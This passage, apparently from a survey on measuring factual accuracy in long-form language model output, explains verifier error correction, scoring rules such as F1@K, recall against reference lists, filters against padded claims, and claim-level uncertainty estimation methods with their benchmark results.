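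Research reports may need a more thorough search. Huang and colleagues' verifier, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report to interpret a claim, then searches for a range of documents and summarizes them. It generates follow-up questions about details the summaries may have left out, and searches again if there is still not enough evidence. On the researchers' own benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. However, verifiers of this kind also proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels, which may have given DeepFact-Eval an advantage.

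### How verifier errors distort a score

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. The verifier accepts 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, or 855 true claims and 30 false ones, so the measured factual precision is 88.5%. This is close to the correct 90%, even though the verifier missed nearly a third of the errors. It also rejected 45 true claims along with 70 false ones, so about 39% of the claims it flagged were true.

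The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out here, but they won't for every model. With the same error rates, the verifier would report 62.5% for a model if 50% of its claims were true, and 93.05% if 97% were true. The score is too high when less than about 86% of a model's claims are true, and too low when more than that are true.

Verifier errors also make models look more alike. The models with 90% and 97% true precision differ by 7 points, but their reported scores differ by only 4.55. Each extra point of true precision raises the score by only 0.65 points, because the verifier accepts 95% of true claims but also 30% of false ones (0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65). If it still accepted 95% of true claims but accepted 66% of false ones, about SAFE's rate in *EAVer*, the gap would shrink to about 2 points.

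### Correcting the score

If the verifier's error rates are known, one can work backwards from the reported score to the true one. *T* is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and *F* is the share of false claims that it accepts:

Reported precision = *T* × true precision + *F* × (1 − true precision)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

True precision = (reported precision − *F*) ÷ (*T* − *F*)

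In the example, (0.885 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.90, the correct figure. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how researchers find *T* and *F*: they have people label a sample and compare those labels with the verifier's verdicts. The correction can therefore only recover the score those people would have given, including their mistakes.

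Using one correction for several models also assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same for every model. This could easily be wrong, because one model's false claims may be more plausible than another's. Suppose a second model has a true precision of 89%, compared with the first model's 90%, but the verifier accepts half of its false claims instead of 30%. The second model would score 90.05% and the first 88.5%, so the worse model would lead by about 1.6 points. Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates would give 92.4% and 90%, which widens that lead to 2.4 points.

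Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader's accuracy can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered exam questions, and another model graded the answers. The difference *T* − *F* measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. With Gemma 4 as the grader, it was similar for both models in mathematics, at 0.64 and 0.67, but in biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models' scores favored the wrong model with high confidence. These graders judged whole answers rather than separate claims, so the differences may be larger or smaller in claim-by-claim checking.

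A safer approach is to have people label a sample of each model's answers. Fiedler also tested a method called PPI++, which adjusts the human score on the sample using the difference between the grader's scores on the sample and on the full set of answers. In simulations, it worked better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the grader was weak or when its errors differed between models.

Labelling a separate sample of claims for each model takes a lot of work, especially for accurate models, because they make few false claims. Finding 100 false claims would take about 1,000 labels for a model that is right 90% of the time, and more than 3,000 for one that is right 97% of the time. Even with 100 false claims, if the observed *F* is 30%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected precision in the first example between 88% and 91%.

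## How should the verdicts be combined into one score?

Factual precision is the usual way to combine verdicts into one score, but there are others. Suppose a verifier scores each of an answer's ten claims from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports it. Nine score 1, and one scores 0.1, which counts as unsupported.

| Rule | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share supported (precision) | What proportion of the claims have support? | 90% |
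| All or nothing | Does every claim have support? | No |
| Worst claim | How weak is the weakest claim? | 0.10 |
| Harmonic mean | How good are the claims overall, if weak ones count heavily? | 0.53 |
| Weighted by importance | How much of what matters has support? | 64%, if the weak claim counts five times as much as each of the others |
| F1@K | Is the answer both accurate and informative enough? | 0.60, if 20 supported claims would be enough |

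The all-or-nothing and worst-claim rules suit readers who could be harmed by a single error, but they also let a single mistake by the verifier determine the score.

The harmonic mean differs from the all-or-nothing rule only when the verifier gives graded scores, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. With graded scores, it becomes more lenient as the text gets longer. With forty claims instead of ten, the result in the example would be 0.82.

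### Averages and refusals

Researchers have to combine scores from hundreds of answers to compare models. FActScore averages the scores across answers, which estimates how accurate a typical answer is. Pooling all the claims instead estimates how likely a randomly chosen claim is to be supported.

Either way, the evaluator must decide how to score refusals. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, while InstructGPT declined only 0.5%. FActScore excludes refusals, which puts ChatGPT 15.8 points ahead (58.3% against 42.5%). If each refusal counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0% and 42.3%, and the lead would shrink to 7.7 points.

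Counting refusals as zero removes the reward for avoiding hard questions, but it gives "I don't know" the same score as an entirely false biography. Min and colleagues report the score alongside the share of questions answered, so readers can judge refusals for themselves.

### F1@K: rewarding longer answers

Precision tends to favor short answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, its precision was 94.5% at about 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words, although the longer biographies contained far more correct information.

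F1@K, the score that SAFE and VeriScore use, is meant to counter this. If an answer makes *N* claims and *S* of them have support, then:

Precision = *S* ÷ *N*

Recall = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. If no claim has support, the score is zero.

The choice of *K* can affect which answer scores higher. Suppose answer A has 9 supported claims out of 10, and answer B has 32 out of 40.

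| | Precision | F1@K with *K* = 10 | F1@K with *K* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 90% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Answer B | 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Answer A scores higher than B only if *K* is 10 or less. At *K* = 11, A's score falls to 0.86, while B's is still 0.89.

F1@K can also reward guessing. While an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*N* + *K*). Suppose *K* is 40 and answer A adds ten guesses, three of which are supported. Its precision falls from 90% to 60%, but its F1@K rises from 0.36 to 0.40. In general, adding a claim to an answer below the target raises its expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score, which for answer A was 18% before the guesses.

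Song and colleagues set *K* separately for each type of text, as the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a few that write long answers can raise the median and lower the other models' scores. Wan and colleagues call this way of setting *K* circular because *K* comes from the same automatic system that does the scoring. They also point out that adding trivial claims to an answer after it reaches *K* doesn't lower its score.

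Values of *K* differ widely. *RAPID* (2025), which describes a system for writing long articles, uses 300 to penalize articles with few claims. At that value, an answer with 40 claims, all supported, would score only 0.24. A value of *K* chosen for one splitting method also may not suit another. Suppose *K* is 30 and one method finds 20 claims in a text while another finds 40. If 90% of the claims are supported in both cases, the text scores 0.72 with the first method and 0.95 with the second.

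Wan and colleagues replace the fixed *K* with a number that annotators set for each answer, *K′*, and penalize any difference from it in either direction:

Recall = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(γ × |*S* − *K′*|))

The constant γ sets how steep the penalty is. The penalty removes the reward for padding. However, *K′* is the number of claims a checker should extract from that particular answer, not the number a good answer would contain, so an answer that makes a single, supported claim can get full marks. Unsupported claims also count against an answer twice, since they lower its precision and move *S* further from *K′*.

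### Measuring recall against a list

A more direct way to measure recall is to list the information an answer should contain and check how much of it is there. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,096 questions in *VeriFact*. For 649 questions that people had asked chatbots, they collected answers from four language models and listed the claims that web evidence supported. For 447 questions from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, they made the lists from popular answers written by people.

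| Model | Precision, chatbot questions | Recall, lists from models | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall, lists from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |

GPT-4o's precision is similar for both sets of questions, but its recall is more than four times as high on the lists made from models' answers as on the Reddit lists. GPT-4o and Llama helped write the lists made from models' answers, and the researchers warn that this may inflate their scores. The four models with this warning had the four highest recall scores of the twelve tested. Llama dropped from fourth place to ninth on the Reddit lists, although the gaps between models there are small.

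Mistral contributed nothing to the lists and its recall fell just as sharply, so models getting credit for their own claims can't explain the whole difference. Language models may give similar answers to one another, while people on Reddit bring up a wider range of points. An answer with a recall of 16.5% isn't necessarily poor, since few readers would want everything several Reddit users thought worth mentioning.

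A list also works only if the question has a reasonably complete answer. The researchers left out questions such as the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because many different answers would be acceptable. Even with a suitable question, recall doesn't show whether the answer addresses the main point. When asked *why* English was not the official language of the United States, one model's answer was only that the country had no official language at the federal level. This gave no reason, but its precision was 100% and its recall 33.7%.

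Another option is to build the list from documents. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents about the question, extract claims from them and check which ones the answer covers. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but this doesn't fit their LongFact results well, where three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The scores for biographies also look more like a problem with the evidence than with the models. Precision was 6% to 14%, far below what other studies report, and the lists averaged 11 claims. If the retrieved documents contain little about a person, many true claims will look unsupported and the list will be incomplete.

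A coarser method, ICAT, combines an answer's factual accuracy with its coverage of subtopics. According to *Plan-and-Refine* (2025), either people or a language model can supply the subtopics. Checking subtopics avoids listing every detail, but it still requires deciding which subtopics belong.

It is hard to tell which of these methods measures recall best. As *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out, existing benchmarks don't include answers labelled for completeness. Liu and colleagues, who developed TriQua, measure only precision because they consider both *K* and reference lists subjective.

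### Repeated and trivial claims

Padding an answer with trivial claims can raise both its precision and its F1@K. If 6 of an answer's 10 claims are supported, its precision is 60%. Adding 10 trivial supported claims, such as that its subject exists or is a person, would raise its precision to 80%.

Repetition also happens without any attempt to raise the score. Wan and colleagues examined 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one answer about two types of knowledge, and found problems with 39 of them. Many were near-duplicates, such as one claim that a priori knowledge "is justified using reason" and another that it "is based on pure reason". Each duplicate is counted again, so repeating a true claim raises precision and repeating a false one lowers it.

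TriQua removes exact duplicates. In one example, a sentence says that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. TriQua attaches the club to both trophies, which gives four pieces of information, but it counts the club only once. Removing exact duplicates still leaves trivial claims and claims that repeat others in different words.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, propose a more thorough filter that works between the splitting and checking steps:

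1. A language model trained to recognize entailment checks whether each claim follows from the original text. The user sets the minimum share of selected claims that must pass.
2. The same kind of model looks for claims that entail one another. Core can keep "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" or "Michael Collins was a pilot", but not both.
3. Another model estimates how easy each claim would be to guess from statements that are true of almost anyone in the category, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". The harder a claim is to guess, the more weight it gets.
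4. An optimization program selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, and only these count towards precision.

The weight is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability. A claim with a 99% chance of being true of any famous person gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with a 5% chance gets about 3. The method also keeps a text from raising its score by listing every possibility. If a text says that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one claim is true, so the precision is 50%. Core instead selects the combined claim that it landed both ways, which is false, so the score is zero.

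To test Core, the researchers trained two language models, one of them Mistral 7B, to write bad biographies. One version of each model stated the obvious, and another repeated easy claims in different words. The researchers compared these biographies with ordinary ones from Mistral 7B.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
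| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Trivial biographies from GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, had a higher FActScore than Mistral's ordinary ones. With Core, every kind of bad biography scored below the ordinary ones. In another test, the researchers put errors into good biographies and then added filler. With enough filler, the faulty versions scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but not with Core.

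These tests show that Core lowers the scores of padded texts. The researchers did not compare its results with human judgements, so the tests don't show whether it makes the scores of ordinary texts more accurate. On medical questions, it lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. This may be partly because Core tends to select detailed claims, and one wrong detail makes the whole claim unsupported. Like ordinary precision, Core also does not penalize omissions.

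### When some claims matter more

Core gives weight to claims that are hard to guess, but these aren't always important. A person's middle name, for example, is hard to guess but rarely matters. Ordinary precision doesn't account for importance either, so in a medical answer it gives a wrong middle name the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, compare two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One correctly names the Zhuang but gives their population as more than 18 million instead of more than 19 million. The other names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer makes four claims and gets one wrong, so both score 75%, though the second fails to answer the question.

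Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured this problem with 6,733 questions. A language model answered each one, then made two altered versions of the answer, one with the most important piece of information falsified and one with it removed. Falsifying it lowered the FActScore by only about 5% to 7%, and removing it made almost no difference.

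VITAL has a language model label each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" for answering the question. It then calculates precision for the vital claims alone and flags the answer if any of them lacks support. Responses to questions with a single correct answer averaged 22 claims, about 4 of them vital. One wrong vital claim would therefore lower ordinary precision by about 5 percentage points and vital precision by about 25.

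The flag is more likely to raise false alarms on open-ended questions, where about 11 claims per answer were vital. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims would flag about 43% of answers with 11 vital claims, all of them true, compared with 19% of answers with 4. The test may also overstate how well VITAL works, because language models chose both which information to falsify and which claims to call vital, and people might have chosen differently.

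Other methods give each claim a numerical weight. Ning and colleagues ask several strong models the same question and weight each claim by how many of their answers include it, much as the Pyramid method did with human summaries. Their weighted scores correlated at 0.70 with human judgements. The reported p-value of 0.036 fits a comparison of only nine models, the number they tested, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

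How often models mention something is also an imperfect guide to its importance. Most biographies give a birthplace, but few answers about a drug may mention a rare and dangerous interaction. Strong models are unlikely to say that the Han are a minority, so counting mentions can't show that this error concerns the main point of the question.

Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each claim on their reference list from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. They convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and add the two to get the claim's weight. Recall is the total weight of the claims the answer covers, divided by the total weight of the list. Suppose a list about the invented scientist Mara Lindqvist contains the Holm Prize (weight 2), the job in Oslo (1.5) and the birthplace (0.5). An answer that leaves out only the prize has an unweighted recall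 of 67% but a weighted recall of 50%.

In medicine, the weights can reflect possible harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) scores the actions that AI systems recommend in medical cases, using experts' ratings of how appropriate each action is. Recommending a harmful action and leaving out a necessary one both count as errors. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of systems stable, which is a sensible statistical reason but doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

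Assigning the weights can be cheap, but getting consistent grades is harder. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, had two language models grade 880 pieces of information as critical, supporting or peripheral for about $44. The two models disagreed on 15.2% of the 613 pieces used for the main evaluation. Another 158 pieces already had a grade from an earlier step, and the new grade matched it for 71.5% of them.

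Equal weights avoid these disagreements, but they also assume that all claims matter equally, which is clearly wrong for drug doses and middle names. A few broad categories with published definitions are easier to defend than precise weights, because readers can see why a claim was classed as critical and can object.

### Choosing a rule for the task

Average precision per answer is a good starting point for comparing models on the same questions, if it is reported with the number of claims per answer and the share of questions answered. Anyone who needs a single number can use F1@K, but should calculate it for several values of *K*. If the same model leads at *K* = 10, 20 and 40, the choice of *K* hardly matters. If the lead changes, the better model depends on how much detail users want.

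For medical or legal advice, the most useful result is whether any critical claim lacks support and whether any required warning is missing. Specialists should decide in advance which claims are critical and which warnings are required. False alarms are common, so a person should review flagged answers instead of having the system reject them automatically.

Recall against a list works best when the required content is known beforehand, as in a summary of a given document or an answer to an exam question. A filter such as Core is most useful when developers train a model to score higher, since the model may otherwise learn to pad its answers. An editor correcting a single article may not need a score. A list of the unsupported claims, most important first, would be more useful.

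## Can the model's own doubt about each claim be measured?

Researchers can estimate how confident the model that wrote the text is in each claim from its behavior, for example by asking it the same question several times and checking whether its answers change. "Doubt" here means something measurable and doesn't imply that the model feels unsure.

A single confidence figure for a long answer is ambiguous, as *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) warns, repeating a point from an earlier paper. "70% confident" could mean a 70% chance that the whole answer is right, or certainty that 70% of it is right. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 70% chance of being correct, about seven should be correct, but the chance that all ten are is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A separate confidence figure for each claim avoids the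 ambiguity and shows where the errors are likely to be.

### Checking whether the model repeats itself

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, assume that the less certain a model is about a question, the more its answers will vary. Their method works like this:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. One of the answers is the one to check.
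2. Split that answer into sentences. A variant called LUQ-Atomic splits it into claims instead.
3. For each claim and each of the other answers, have a small model estimate the probability that the answer entails the claim and the probability that it contradicts it.
4. Calculate the support from each answer and take the average.

Support from one answer = *p*(entails) ÷ (*p*(entails) + *p*(contradicts))

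Claim confidence = average support from all the other answers

The formula leaves out a third possibility, that the answer neither entails nor contradicts the claim. Suppose one of the other answers about the invented scientist Mara Lindqvist doesn't mention a birthplace. The small model might give "entails" 2%, "contradicts" 1% and "neither" 97%. The support for "Mara Lindqvist was born in Bergen" is then 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.67. Using *p*(entails) alone would give 0.02, and using 1 − *p*(contradicts) would give 0.99. The choice of formula matters because repeated answers often leave out different details.

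Zhang and colleagues tested the sentence version on biographies by six models. Higher uncertainty went with lower FActScores, with correlations from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. They attribute GPT-4's weaker result to the fact that it often declined questions it might get wrong, which left few highly uncertain answers. LUQ-Atomic did better than the sentence version. These correlations are for whole answers, so they show that the method can identify people a model tends to write about inaccurately, which is easier than finding the wrong claims in one person's biography.

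### Turning claims into questions

A model's answers may also vary because it chooses different details to mention. Long-form semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by asking about each claim directly. A language model writes a question that the claim would answer, such as "In what year did Mara Lindqvist win the Holm Prize?" The original model answers it several times without seeing its earlier text. A program then groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they are spread:

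Entropy = −Σ *p* × log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give 1989, the entropy is 0. If six give 1989, three give 1988 and one gives 1990, it is about 0.90, using natural logarithms.

Many claims don't convert into good questions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a comparison of these methods by Bouchard and colleagues, gives the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and the model may give a different one each time without being wrong or unsure. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. A question about the full sentence, which lists all five professions, works better because the complete list is the only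 correct answer.

Another problem is that consistent answers may contradict the claim. If the text says 1988 but the model answers 1989 ten times in a row, the entropy is 0 and the claim looks reliable. The versions Bouchard and colleagues tested have this weakness because they compare the new answers only with one another.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, instead give a claim the highest possible uncertainty if the new answer disagrees with it. They did this to apply methods designed for short answers to claims from long ones. It generally worked better than pairing each claim with its new question, and averaging the results of five questions per claim helped further. The methods still did worse on long answers than on short trivia questions.

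### Linking claims and answers in a graph

Graph methods, which Mingjian Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, use claims from all the repeated answers. A language model splits every answer into claims and merges the lists. A program then links each claim to every answer that entails it. The number of links a claim has is simply the number of answers that support it, but other measures take account of the whole network. One of these is *closeness centrality*:

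Closeness = smallest possible total distance to everything else in the graph ÷ actual total distance

Suppose the model writes three answers about Lindqvist, labeled A, B and C. All three mention Bergen, A and B mention the job in Oslo, only A gives the year of the prize, and only C mentions the cod research. The claim about Bergen links directly to every answer and scores 1. The prize year and the cod research each link directly to one answer, but the prize year scores 0.60 and the cod research 0.53 because A has more in common with the other answers than C does.

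### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The probabilities a model computes while writing give a faster signal of doubt than generating repeated answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A low probability may reflect doubt about a fact, or just that there are several good ways to phrase the sentence.

*Claim-conditioned probability* is meant to separate a model's doubt about facts from its doubt about wording. It examines the likely alternatives to the tokens that matter to the meaning. If "1989" was almost as probable as "1988", that suggests doubt about the year, but a close choice between "won" and "received" suggests doubt only about wording.

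Claim-conditioned probability did poorly in tests by Fan, Duan and Xu (*IUQ*, 2026). They measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct claim above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The method averaged 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on LongFact questions. Counting how many of five repeated answers entailed the claim did better, scoring 0.83 and 0.72. Methods based on token probabilities also need access to those probabilities, which the researchers did not have for GPT-4o.

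Another cheap option is to ask the model how confident it is. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained two small models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. One training method, reinforcement learning, gave the model a reward based on this formula:

Reward for a sentence = 1 + [*f* × log *c* + (1 − *f*) × log(1 − *c*)] ÷ *R*

Here *f* is a fact-checker's rating of the sentence and *c* is the model's stated confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and *R* is a constant. The reward is highest when *c* equals *f*. For a completely false sentence, the part in square brackets is −0.11 if the model states a confidence of 0.1, −0.69 at 0.5 and −2.30 at 0.9. The model is therefore penalized much more for being confidently wrong than for being unsure.

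After training, versions of Llama 3 were much better calibrated than LUQ. On biographies, the average gap between confidence and factuality was 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the version, compared with 29.5 for LUQ. Ranking improved less, with a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.69 against LUQ's 0.64. Part of the calibration gain may come from training on rated sentences, since LUQ's scores were not adjusted in this way. The trained versions were also about 20 times faster than LUQ because they wrote their scores along with the answer.

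A score can be well calibrated without being useful. If 90% of sentences are correct, a model that rates its confidence in every sentence as 9 out of 10 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help find the errors. On questions about topics from real chatbot conversations, the untrained Llama model's stated confidence had an average calibration gap of 6 points, but its correlation with factuality was just 0.09. LUQ had a larger gap, 21.5 points, but a correlation of 0.57.

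LoVeC also scores sentences rather than claims, so some of the ambiguity returns. A score of 5 could mean that half of the sentence is wrong, or that the model is unsure about all of it.

### How the methods compare

Bouchard and colleagues tested most of these approaches on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each question, the model wrote one answer to check and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded each claim against Wikipedia, and the researchers left out subjective claims.

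The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. For the graph and question methods, it uses whichever version did best for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the other answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Stated confidence, without special training | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

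Simple entailment was within 0.01 of the best method in every case. The version that used *p*(entails) alone also ranked claims better than LUQ's formula, perhaps because it gives a low score to answers that don't mention the claim.

For an answer with 25 claims, simple entailment also needs only about 11 extra calls to a language model, compared with about 31 for the graph methods and 176 for the question methods. Five repeated answers work almost as well as ten, so using five would reduce the number of calls further.

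The best AUROC for each combination of model and question set ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Even at 0.80, the score would rank one in five pairs of correct and incorrect claims in the wrong order. Results may be worse on obscure subjects, because the researchers chose science and geography topics with long Wikipedia articles.

Calibration was poor for most methods. The researchers grouped claims by confidence and measured the average gap between the confidence and the share that were correct. The gap was 10 to 15 percentage points for simple entailment on biographies, and usually over 60 points for three of the five graph measures. One of these, PageRank, divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the graph, so each gets a tiny score. These scores can still rank claims usefully, but a PageRank of 0.01 doesn't mean a 1% chance of being correct.

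### Combining confidence scores

Bouchard and colleagues also combined the claim scores to predict each answer's factual precision, and averaging them worked best overall. With the best method for each model, the average score's correlation with precision was 0.60 to 0.74 on biographies and 0.37 to 0.62 on science and geography. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, probably because most long answers contain at least one low-scoring claim, even if the rest are accurate.

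The researchers still suggest the lowest score for high-risk uses, but they tested only how well it predicted average accuracy, so it's unclear whether it reliably identifies answers that contain an error.

Splitting an answer into claims doesn't always help much if the goal is one score for the whole text. On biographies, BERTScore, which measures how similar whole answers are to one another, had correlations of 0.54 to 0.67, while averaging the entailment scores of individual claims gave 0.56 to 0.73. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the difference was about 0.01.

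Researchers have also combined methods. Adding LUQ's scores to LoVeC's raised the rank correlation with factuality by about 5 points. For short questions, Bakman and colleagues put 19 scores on a common scale and averaged them. With GPT-4o-mini, the average beat the best single method on trivia by 0.83 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On mathematics problems, it did slightly worse than the best single method, 0.67 to 0.69. They did not test combinations on long answers.

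### Removing the doubtful claims

Claim confidence can also help to edit an answer. In *uncertainty-aware decoding*, a program removes claims whose confidence is below a threshold, and a language model rewrites the rest as a text. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the half of the claims with the lowest confidence from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

The filter improved accuracy, but more than half of the claims it removed were correct. Of every 100 claims, 72 were correct before filtering. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were correct, so it removed about 23 of the 28 errors along with about 27 correct claims.

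The filter may remove the true claims a reader most wants. Entailment scores depend partly on how often a model mentions something, so a correct but unusual detail can look as doubtful as an invented one. If only one of six answers mentions Lindqvist's work on cod, the filter may remove that claim even if the model would answer correctly whenever someone asked what Lindqvist studied.

The edited text can also seem more reliable than it is, because about one claim in ten is still wrong and the reader can no longer see which parts were uncertain. Bouchard and colleagues' software therefore provides the original answer, the confidence for each claim, and a record of what it removed. Marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them would keep the information and let the reader decide what to check.

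The threshold may also need adjusting for new subjects. Bouchard and colleagues report that thresholds chosen on one of their two question sets worked almost as well on the other, with F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.84. But accepting every claim would have scored about 0.81 on the biography set and 0.85 on the other, so this test could hardly detect a bad threshold.

Bakman and colleagues found larger problems with short questions. They chose thresholds to catch a given share of errors, then compared that target with the share they actually caught. When Llama 3 judged whether its own trivia answers were true, the average difference was 3.5 percentage points if the threshold came from other trivia questions, but 25.5 points if it came from mathematics problems. Under certain assumptions, conformal prediction can set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate.

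### When the model is consistently wrong

The main objection to all of these methods is that they can miss a mistake the model makes every time, such as a wrong year it learned in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies had 28 errors per 100 claims, and about 5 of those errors were in the half of the claims the model was more confident about.

Fan and colleagues point out that some consistent mistakes can also follow from an earlier mistake in the same text. A model may get a person's profession wrong early in a biography, then invent a career to match. Several biographies can agree because they all start with the same mistake. But if someone asks only about the profession, the model may give different answers.

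Their method, IUQ, therefore combines entailment with questions. It generates up to three questions about each claim and has the model answer them separately. The model then estimates how far the answers contradict the claim and everything before it in the text. The share that does not contradict them is the claim's *faithfulness*, *F*. Because an invented career may follow from an invented profession, a contradiction also counts against later claims:

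Weight for claim *i* = sum of (1 − *F*(*j*)) × e^(−λ(*i* − *j*)) for every claim *j* up to and including *i*

The effect shrinks as the distance between the claims grows, at a rate set by λ. Fan and colleagues then multiply this weight by the claim's agreement score and call the result uncertainty. Taken literally, this would give zero uncertainty to a claim that no other answer supports, so the program they tested presumably combines the two differently.

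Across six models, IUQ raised the average AUROC on biographies from 0.83 with simple entailment to 0.86, and on LongFact from 0.72 to 0.74. Most of the gain on biographies seems to come from the separate questions. In a test with four of the models, passing doubt on to later claims added less than 0.01. The method takes considerable extra work, since GPT-4o had to write 31,299 short answers to check 235 biographies of 50 people.

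The questions can reveal doubt that the original context hid, but finding errors learned in training still takes outside evidence.

### How much do faulty labels distort the results?

Mistakes in the labels can make a confidence score look worse than it is. If a score gives a true claim high confidence but the grader wrongly marks the claim as false, the test counts this against the score. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, estimate the effect of random labelling errors when there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect items:

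Fall in AUROC ≈ share of labels that are wrong × (2 × true AUROC − 1)

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect uncertainty score would have a measured AUROC of 0.90 instead of 1. By the same calculation, a measured AUROC of 0.80 would correspond to a true one of about 0.88, and 0.67 to about 0.71.

A grader error rate near 10% is plausible in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison. When they had GPT-4o regrade a sample of claims, it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 89% to 92% of them. However, the two graders may share some mistakes, and the mistakes may not be random. If the grader marks as true the plausible falsehoods that the original model repeats with confidence, the confidence scores will look better than they are.

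Amit and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks with exactly one correct answer, which a program can check perfectly. Their benchmark, SALT, includes multiplying matrices, predicting the output of computer code, solving logic problems, and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner. Each small part of the answer, such as one number in a matrix, counts as a unit. They tested more than 50 models using token probabilities and stated confidence.

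Even with perfect labels, the confidence scores were often poor at finding errors within an answer. For many models, the AUROC for units in the same answer was between 0.45 and 0.70. Faulty labels therefore can't be the only reason that confidence scores perform badly. Pooling units from many answers can hide this weakness, because a method can look accurate by separating harder tasks from easier ones, even if it can't find the wrong numbers in either.

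The results also support Fan and colleagues' idea that one mistake can lead to others. In the DNA task, when the researchers changed correct letters in a model's partial answer to wrong ones, the model made more mistakes in what followed, even though each letter depends only on the original sequence.

Agreement between repeated answers worked best on factual text, but SALT provides less evidence about it because Amit and colleagues did not include it in their main tests. Their tasks are also very different from biographies. On SALT, confidence scores were better at ranking whole lines than small units, whereas Bouchard and colleagues had more success with claims than with sentences.

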